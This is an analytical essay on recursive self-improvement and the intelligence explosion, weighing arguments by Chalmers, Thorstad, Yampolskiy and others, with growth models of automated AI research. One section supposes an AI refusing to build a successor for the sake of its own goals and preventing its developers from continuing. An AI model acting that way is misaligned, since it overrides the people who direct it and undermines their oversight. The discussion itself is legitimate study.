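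Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for this to be a fair test. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, and he could not have had a complicated new mental mechanism that others lacked. If an adaptation needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination much. The enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide to what large differences in intelligence can do.

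Chollet's argument about bottlenecks holds up better than the rest of his case. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any problem-solving process. But he expects improvement in one part of a system to make another part the bottleneck, preventing an explosion. This is a serious argument against acceleration, but it still allows a system to build something somewhat better than itself.

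The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay in *The New Yorker*. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that dates the essay to 31 March 2021, largely agrees that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. Chiang likened the idea of an intelligence explosion to the ontological argument, according to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*. That argument tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God as the greatest conceivable being. The comparison fits the three-line bootstrapping argument, which gets its conclusion from a definition, but it fits less well with arguments that rely on evidence about how AI research works.

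Chiang also asked how far anyone can optimise a system for generality, so that it can handle situations it has never encountered. He thought some improvement was possible, but that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit. But an accelerating series could run for a long time and then stop at a limit far above human ability, and a single better successor needs only a little room for improvement.

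Chiang compares AI systems to compilers, programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. A programmer can use an optimising compiler to speed up the compiler itself, but only up to a point. Yampolskiy illustrates the same pattern with a program that might gain 20% in speed the first time it processes its own code, 3% the second time and soon nothing. The gains from a feedback loop can therefore shrink quickly. However, an optimising compiler has to leave a program's results unchanged, so the faster version finds the same optimisations, only sooner. An AI researcher can replace the whole method, as people did when they moved from hand-written chess rules to neural networks.

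### Is there a universal level of intelligence?

Even if some systems can improve on themselves, those below a certain level of ability may soon get stuck. Hall asks whether there is also a level above which a learning system can improve itself without limit. He calls this level universality, by analogy with computers. Given enough time and memory, a very simple computer can run any program that a more elaborate one can, so past a certain point better hardware only makes a computer faster.

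When Hall was writing, researchers had built many programs meant to keep learning, and all of them had stalled, so critics called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thought that two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, had come closest to open-ended learning before they too stalled. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Every learning system has to favour some patterns over others, and favouring them more strongly makes it learn faster but narrows the range of what it can learn. A system that learns fast enough to be useful might therefore be too narrow to be universal.

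On the other side, Hall points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that would eventually find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also argues that evolution faced the same problem as AM. As a search builds more complicated structures, it has many more possibilities to try, so evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so some technique must keep the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it.

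Hall's comparison with Neanderthals is weaker. Their brains were about 10% larger than ours, but he reports that their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He infers that modern humans crossed some mental threshold. Hall admits that experts dispute why the Neanderthals disappeared, and a difference in inventiveness could have causes other than a new kind of mind. He bases his conclusion that universality is possible mainly on the example of the scientific community.

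The record of failure has changed since 2007. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated, and rewrite the software that lets them act as agents. It also cites AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that discovers algorithms that feed back into AI development infrastructure. These loops show that machines can help build better machines, which the old failures had put in doubt. But the loops are partial, and none shows that a system can improve without limit.

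The bootstrapping argument requires much less than universality. A system that could improve on itself five times before getting stuck would still have built something more capable than itself. If Hall is right that humans are already universal, later machines will be faster and hold more information, but they will not understand anything that people could never learn. Speed alone would still matter a great deal. Hall estimates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on hardware of the same cost could produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

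### Limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy's survey collects many other possible limits, including some on what any system could achieve. Physics restricts how much computation a given amount of matter can do, no machine can improve on perfect play in a solved game such as checkers, and some mathematical problems have no general solution. He accepts that we are probably very far from such limits, so they are poor reasons to doubt that the next successor could be more capable.

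Improving a mind may require understanding it. A squirrel is not intelligent enough to understand a squirrel's brain, and Yampolskiy suggests that any system may likewise be too complex for itself to understand. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The problem might even get worse as systems become smarter, because the difficulty of understanding a system could grow faster than its ability to understand. A system also cannot predict its own thoughts by running a complete model of itself, since the model would fill its memory and leave no room for the result.

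This is not a serious obstacle, because engineers mostly do not have to understand a mind to improve it. The people who train frontier models cannot explain what most of the weights do, but they understand the training procedure, change it, and measure whether the resulting model is better. A superintelligence could improve its successors in the same way.

That makes measurement important, and Yampolskiy is more convincing about the difficulties of measuring improvement. Most changes strengthen some abilities and weaken others, so it may be unclear whether a new version that is better at chess and worse at poker is an improvement. He also thinks nobody knows how to test intelligence above their own level. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, so they may build up over generations until a system malfunctions or misjudges its successors.

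He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given interesting property, such as being very intelligent. He acknowledges that this matters much less for a program designed for a purpose. A developer only has to judge the few candidates it has built.

### How could a maker trust its successor?

A more capable successor can also use its abilities for something its maker did not want. This is difficult to check in advance because the maker would have to be about as clever as the successor to predict its every move. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician who stressed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

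People can already reason to some extent about systems whose actions they cannot predict. The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but knew how it searched and could justifiably believe that it was trying to win. A parent AI would need a similarly general belief about its successor, such as "whatever it does will be safe", without working through each action.

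In their 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a way to make such a belief certain. An agent tiles if it builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to the paper, describes the problem they found.

Suppose a parent uses a formal system of logic, *T*, which includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe, meaning that the action will either achieve the parent's goal or change nothing important. The parent wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses *T*. By inspecting the child's design, the parent can prove that the child will act only when it has proved the action safe. To approve the child, the parent must also conclude that the action really will be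 safe, which requires it to accept the principle "if *T* can prove something, then it is true".

A consistent *T* cannot accept this principle in general because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* can prove *S*, then *S*" only when it can already prove *S*. To see why this rules out the principle, let *S* be the statement that a particular action is safe, and suppose *T* proves "if *T* can prove *S*, then *S*".

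1. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* can prove *L*, then *S*".
2. If *T* could prove *L*, it could also prove "if *T* can prove *L*, then *S*". It could confirm that it had proved *L* as well, and would therefore have a proof of *S*.
3. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *T* can prove *L*, then *T* can prove *S*".
4. Combining this with the supposition, *T* proves "if *T* can prove *L*, then *S*".
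5. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
6. *T* can confirm that it has proved *L*, and by step 4 it concludes *S*.

None of these steps uses any fact about the action, so a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that any action is safe, even blowing up the laboratory. The resulting problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is that a parent that requires proof cannot approve a child that reasons in the same proof system, even though the child is as trustworthy as the parent.

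The parent could approve a child that uses a weaker system. If *T*+1 is *T* with an added axiom that *T* is consistent, and *T*+2 extends *T*+1 in the same way, then an agent that starts with *T*+5 can build one with *T*+4, and so on. But this sequence ends after a few generations. Starting from an infinitely high level does not help, because any descending series of such levels ends after a finite number of steps. Each child can also prove less than its parent, whereas the bootstrapping argument needs successors that reason better than their makers.

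Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the obstacle. In one, each system trusts the next under a condition that holds at every step, although the system cannot prove that it always will. This lets agents of equal strength build one another indefinitely, but as a side effect, the agents in the standard example believe that the usual axioms of set theory are inconsistent. In another, the agent reasons with an unknown number *k*, and if its successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the agent can conclude only that it is safe for *k* − 1. The designers can make *k* as large as they like, but it is unclear what a real agent should take *k* to mean. The *Walkthrough* describes these results as technical victories and does not propose either system for a real agent.

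### Testing in place of proof

The Löbian obstacle limits certainty, but it does not stop a system from building a better successor if the system accepts good evidence that the successor is safe. Human developers release models without proof that the models will behave well, relying on tests, past experience and knowledge of how they trained them. Nivel and Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy discusses, argue that experiment is the only feasible way for a system to reprogram itself.

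A maker can also test some abilities it lacks. A weak chess player can pit two strong programs against each other and count the wins, and a program can check a mathematical proof it could not have found. Such tests partly address Yampolskiy's worry about testing intelligence above one's own level, but they work only where checking is much easier than solving. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a far more intelligent system will keep its goals when it has more power.

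Tests can also reward the wrong quality. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own software. Earlier projects usually built on the versions with the highest benchmark scores, assuming these would have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. A developer who always chose the best performer could therefore end up with a worse line of successors.

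The more successors there are, the more reliable the tests have to be. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous flaw that the tests miss, a series of ten has a nearly 10% chance of including one, and a series of 1,000 is almost certain to. This is the best argument for continuing to look for proofs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a system to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself, and argues that language models and better verification tools make this idea worth revisiting. Such proofs could establish exact properties, for example that a program never writes to certain files. But "has the same goals as its maker" is much harder to state precisely enough to prove.

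A developer could also avoid some of the difficulty by leaving part of the system unchanged. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling research, suggests keeping the learning algorithm fixed while letting what it learns become very powerful. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, using the same training procedure throughout. But a superintelligence that could never change its learning algorithm would forgo many possible improvements.

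### Would an AI want to build a successor?

An AI might decide not to build a successor if it could not be sure of the successor's goals. For example, an AI that wants to cure diseases might expect its successor to care about something else. A more capable successor could pursue that other aim more effectively, perhaps using resources the first AI needed. An AI with almost any goal would have a similar reason for caution. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats trust between one AI and the next as a way to study whether safety properties remain stable over time. If human researchers cannot yet guarantee that an AI shares their goals, an AI of similar ability may be no more able to guarantee that its successor will share its goals.

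Whether a cautious AI would refuse to build a successor depends on how much it expects to achieve without one. Suppose it expects to achieve 20% of what it wants on its own, 90% with a successor that shares its goals, and nothing with a successor that doesn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above about 22%. If the AI expects to achieve 80% on its own, that chance has to be above about 89%. An AI that expects to do well on its own therefore has much more reason to refuse than one that is failing, or one that expects a rival to build a successor first.

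The AI may also be able to improve itself without much risk to its goals, for example by making its code run faster, obtaining more chips or building better tools. Larger changes to how it learns would be more dangerous, but it might become good enough at alignment research to make them safely. It would have some advantages over human researchers, since it could study many copies of itself and compare each one before and after a change.

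The argument also depends on the AI caring about the distant future and reasoning carefully about it. An AI that only wanted to finish its current assignment might design a successor because its developer had asked it to. A careless AI might not notice the danger. Yampolskiy mentions a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring, the "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent accepts a harmful change to itself because the reward is high enough. He also describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent keeps postponing an improvement because tomorrow always seems as good a time as today. A deadline, or any real loss from waiting, would give the agent a reason to act.

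The AI may not get to decide whether a successor is built. If it refused to work on one, its developer could retrain it, use a different model or go back to human researchers, and a competitor might have a willing system. A refusal would stop the series only if the AI could also prevent people and other machines from continuing it. Humans are in a similar position now. Many think that building a superintelligence would be dangerous, but this has not stopped the companies trying to build one.

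## Would each generation be enough better to continue the series?

People who expect machines to go far beyond human ability assume that a superintelligence would begin a long series of successors, each improving on its maker by enough to keep the series going. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the most careful version of this argument and identifies the assumption it depends on.

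### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He also calls AI++ "superintelligence", but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is an AI+ and may fall well short of AI++.

The argument has three premises:

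1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will not want one.

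He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain on a computer, and that they should be able to produce intelligence faster than blind evolution did. The bootstrapping argument assumes that people can get this far, so it depends more on the other two premises.

### Methods that can be extended

The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning a method of creating AI that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. If people create AI by such a method, then by definition they can soon create AI+, so the only question is whether the method will be extendible.

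Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that they cannot easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, a process that parents start but did not design and mostly cannot adjust, although genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Emulation might still lead to an extendible method, since researchers could run the copies quickly and experiment on them.

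Much like a parent, a superintelligence made by a method that cannot be extended could make another of its kind but would have to discover a different method to make a better one.

Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. Neural network training has been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly produced more capable models with larger networks, more data and better training procedures. But the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. A method can work for ten rounds of improvement and then stop producing better systems. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that his argument needs only a small extension, from AI to AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods after that.

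### The step from each machine to the next

The amplification premise is a more exact version of Good's argument. Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction, which proves that something holds for every member of a series by showing that it holds for the first and that, if it holds for any member, it also holds for the next.

Suppose that intelligence has a numerical scale on which people are at 100, and that the best machine they can build is at 110. Suppose also that whenever a designer is 10 points more intelligent, the best machine it can build is 10 points more intelligent too. Then the machine at 110 can build one at 120, which can build one at 130, and so on. However high AI++ is on the scale, the series eventually reaches it.

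The step from 110 to 120 relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also states the thesis in ratios. If people at 100 can build a machine at 110, a designer 10% more intelligent can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best they can build. The series then goes 110, 121, 133.1, and takes 49 generations to increase a hundredfold.

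Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, such as a particular family of designs, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

Even if the thesis is true, it implies nothing about speed. At five years per generation, a hundredfold increase would take 245 years. Chalmers therefore separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains and so will complete each step much sooner than people could.

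### Why "always better" is not enough

Even if every machine builds a better one, the series may never pass a given level, because the improvements may shrink too quickly. The table shows four series that start at 100. In the first, each gain is half the previous one. In the second, the gains are 50, half of 50, a third of 50, and so on.

| Generation | Gains of 50, 25, 12.5 ... | Gains of 50, 25, 16.7 ... | Gains of 10 points | Gains of 10% |
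|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 175 | 175 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 191.7 | 130 | 133.1 |
| 4 | 193.8 | 204.2 | 140 | 146.4 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 235.9 | 180 | 214.4 |
| 25 | just under 200 | 290.8 | 350 | 1,083 |

Every machine in the first series is better than its maker, but none reaches 200. The 10% series starts much more slowly, passes 200 at the eighth generation and 1,000 at the twenty-fifth, and has no upper limit. The second series has no upper limit either, even though its gains always shrink, so diminishing gains do not always imply a ceiling. But it needs about 37 million generations to pass 1,000, and in practice it may be hard to distinguish such a series from one with a ceiling.

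McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on these grounds, pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that he had already excluded this, because he counts a machine as the next in the series only if it exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ (delta). This answers the formal objection, but a definition can't guarantee that such a machine exists. If δ is 10 points, the fourth machine in the first series does not count, because it improves on its maker by only about 6, and so the inductive step is false. As Chalmers acknowledges, the dispute is then about whether the proportionality thesis is true.

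Weakening the thesis slightly can greatly change how far the series goes. Suppose that the first machine is 10% better than its makers and that each later percentage gain is 99% as large as the one before. The series eventually levels off at about 17,000 times its starting value. If each gain is instead 95% as large as the one before, it levels off at only about seven times. The first three gains are 10%, 9.9% and 9.8% in the first case, and 10%, 9.5% and 9.0% in the second. Nobody can measure intelligence accurately enough to tell these apart, so the first few generations might not show which series they belonged to.

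### Turing and the average human

Chalmers gives only brief support for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next increase well above 10%. He also compares Alan Turing with an average human. Their design abilities seem to differ by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance.

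The philosopher Thorstad criticises this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). It concerns a single moment in the history of computing, so it cannot show that the same relationship will hold over many rounds of improvement. It also comes from the very beginning of the field, when many easy discoveries remained. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design what he did. The example therefore seems to be about design ability rather than intelligence. Turing's machines also could not design anything themselves, so the example does not reach a second generation.

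Thorstad's objections are sound. Calling the difference between Turing and other people "small" also requires a scale, which Chalmers never provides, and the results suggest the difference was large.

Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher in one of his audiences proposed. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. An AI designer has an advantage because it can change the learner as well as the lessons. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make Good's conclusion plausible.

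### A version without intelligence

Chalmers can avoid part of Thorstad's criticism by dropping the word "intelligence". He then needs an ability *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*, and a second ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises enough. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* the ability to do science. If people can create a system with more *G* than they have, both abilities will explode unless a defeater intervenes.

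This version does not require a single quantity called intelligence, so it also applies to systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. But it needs evidence both that some ability can amplify itself and that other capacities improve with it. Programming ability might amplify itself while scientific ability improves little, and wisdom or happiness even less. Chalmers thinks the link need not be direct, because a brilliant designer with no scientific talent might still be able to design a good scientist.

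The argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, now as a claim about *G*. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis. He thought the prospects for a full intelligence explosion might depend largely on it, and he admitted he had no knockdown argument for it.

As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if machines stopped becoming more intelligent, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being might be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this requires a very large increase in speed, and he does not show how anyone would obtain it.

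### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level.

Steady exponential growth may be too slow for the hypothesis. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. Most advocates therefore expect faster growth, which would have to be sustained. World population grew at an increasing rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

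Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Some part of the research process may be hard to speed up and hold back the rest. Machines will also run into physical limits, just as chip makers have struggled to shrink transistors that are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18. AI researchers might cope better than people with the growing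 amount they need to know, but Thorstad thinks the main difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would remain whoever worked on them.

He uses the same figures against Bostrom, who supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, progress was becoming easier as the systems improved, and an AI that added its own effort would speed it up further. But the effort was not constant, and doubling a machine's transistors does not double its intelligence.

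Thorstad is right about this history, but it does not follow that progress would slow down if machines did the research. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over that period means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling would also double the amount of research they do. If the first doubling took 24 months, the second would take about 14 and the third about 8. Doublings would speed up even as ideas got harder to find, because the amount of research done would grow faster than the amount needed.

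This example shows only that diminishing returns and accelerating progress are compatible. It is not a forecast, because it leaves out a great deal, including the factories that chip makers need. A commenter on Riley Harris's *summary against the singularity hypothesis* makes a similar point, citing work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) on economic growth. Someone points out in reply that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but treats them as a reason for doubt that advocates must overcome with a strong argument.

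That is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts growth by many orders of magnitude, but it matters less to someone who expects only a few better generations. Thorstad concedes that diminishing productivity may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

### Exponential hardware and linear gains

Thorstad's most distinctive evidence concerns how much extra computing power improves performance. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimated the improvement in five fields when people used ten times as much computing power.

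| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Upper limit of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | None |
| Go | 246 Elo points | None |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on an accuracy score | 100 points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | One-third of a degree | No error |
| Oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points in success rate | 100% |

In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. Chess shows why this can happen. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the positions it has to consider by ten, from 10,000 at four moves to a million at six.

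Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

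However, the proportionality thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the quality of its designs, whereas Thompson and colleagues relate computing power to performance. A better designer can find a better algorithm for the same chips. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power. They still find that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess performance. The two influences are difficult to separate because chips and algorithms improved over the same decades.

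Some of the scales also have limits. BP's success rate could not rise by 43 percentage points three times in a row, and no forecast can have less than zero error. Performance on these scales cannot grow exponentially for long, however intelligent the system becomes. Chess and Go ratings have no such limit, but they have a more basic problem.

### The same progress on different scales

An Elo rating measures a player's skill from the results of games. Ord points out that it is the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, the player's strength. In the underlying model, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. By the usual convention, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The table shows a program improving by 400 points at a time against an opponent who stays at 2,000, leaving draws aside.

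| Program's Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, while its chance of winning shows sharply diminishing returns. The chess programs that Thompson and colleagues studied gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which means that their odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 24% a year.

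Even the series that never passes 200 may not level off on another scale. Suppose 200 is a perfect score on a test. The machines at 100, 150, 175 and 187.5 fall short of it by 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 points, so each makes half as many errors as its maker. If we measure ability by how much work a machine does between errors, it doubles every generation.

This weakens Thorstad's argument from performance. He invites advocates of the singularity hypothesis to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess are one such measure. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord notes that time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. But he warns that a system's time horizon could become infinite once it was perfectly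 reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked important human abilities. A measure that grows exponentially is easy to find, but it does not show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

Chalmers's side has the same problem. He concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose three successive machines score 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, so that each scores 100% higher than the last. If we take logarithms to base 2, the scores become 10, 11 and 12, and the gains are 10% and then about 9%. Chalmers answers that we should use only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. But we cannot judge by intuition whether one machine is 10% or 100% more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis has no definite meaning until we have some way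 to measure that difference.

Some conclusions hold whether a quantity or its logarithm is measured. If the quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so switching between them cannot make the growth bounded. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which is measured. Ord also argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how they will change later. This counts against Chalmers's use of Turing, and equally against treating past declines in research productivity as proof that a series of machines would stall. Ord still accepts such measurements as limited evidence.

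A more useful scale would measure a system's ability to build its successor, by how much AI research it can do in a month on a given set of chips. Researchers could use this scale without first agreeing on what intelligence is. If a successor can do twice as much research in a month as its maker, and the next improvement of the same size takes less than twice as much research as the last one, that improvement will arrive sooner than the last one did.

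## Under what conditions would automated AI research accelerate itself?

Automated AI research accelerates itself if each improvement adds more to the supply of research than to the difficulty of the next improvement. Most models of this process track efficiency, or how much research AI systems can do on a given set of chips, and leave out intelligence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

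In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the work grows only by half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, progress speeds up, and the doublings take two months, one and a half months and just over one month. At the break-even point, the work doubles each time and every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

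The returns to research, *r*, measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. This number is 1 at the break-even point, about 0.63 in the example that slows down, and about 1.7 in the one that speeds up.

### Jones's equation

The example assumes that two researchers always achieve twice as much as one, which is rarely true. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and several writers have since applied it to AI:

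dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

When the subject is AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI systems, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. It is unrelated to Chalmers's δ.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, or the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour rises by 1%. It is at most 1, and it is lower when people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
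- β (beta) is above 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the faster they do.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the research staff stays the same size, this growth rate falls as *A* rises. With β = 0.5, for example, it halves when efficiency quadruples. Steady growth therefore requires a growing staff, so that the increase in L^λ cancels the decrease in A^(−β). This happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *L*. The ratio λ/β is *r*. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time the staff doubles.

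As Ord explains, Jones thought technology had provided the extra researchers that economies needed by allowing the population to grow. Ord also describes a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Kremer modelled this as a loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. An AI workforce could grow in response to a new idea much sooner than a human population can, since it expands as soon as its owners run a more efficient system.

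### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do all the research, *L* = *C*·*A*, where *C* is the computing power they run on. Replacing *L* in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only *A* changes on the right-hand side. Each 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by about λ% because it adds labour, and lowers it by about β% because the next idea is harder to find. The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

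Here *r* means λ/β, whereas Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, for example, λ/β is 0.8 and Ord's exponent is 0.85.

The same condition follows from a more general rule in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). Progress accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further progress by more than 1%, once all its effects are added together. Jones's model has two such effects. Existing knowledge affects how easy new discoveries are, which contributes 1−β, and more efficient AI systems supply more labour, which contributes λ if they do all the research.

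This rule also covers research that AI has only partly automated. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research labour by only 0.5%, because people still do much of the work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the two routes add up to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so AI speeds up the research but the research does not accelerate itself. Full automation would raise the total to 1.1, and the research would then accelerate itself. But if β were 0.75, even full automation would bring the total only to 0.85, which is too low for that to happen.

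Full automation is not enough to produce an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out in reply to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" occur. They also do not assume constant elasticities, so a loop could be strong enough to accelerate for a while and then weaken. Their tentative calibration suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger.

### Two worked cases

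A small difference in β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, and 1,024^0.1 is 2, so the growth rate doubles. If β is 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.15). The same ten doublings reduce it to about 35% of its starting value.

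The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if *r* = 1.2 | Months it takes if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Fifth | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| All ten together | 45 | 100 |

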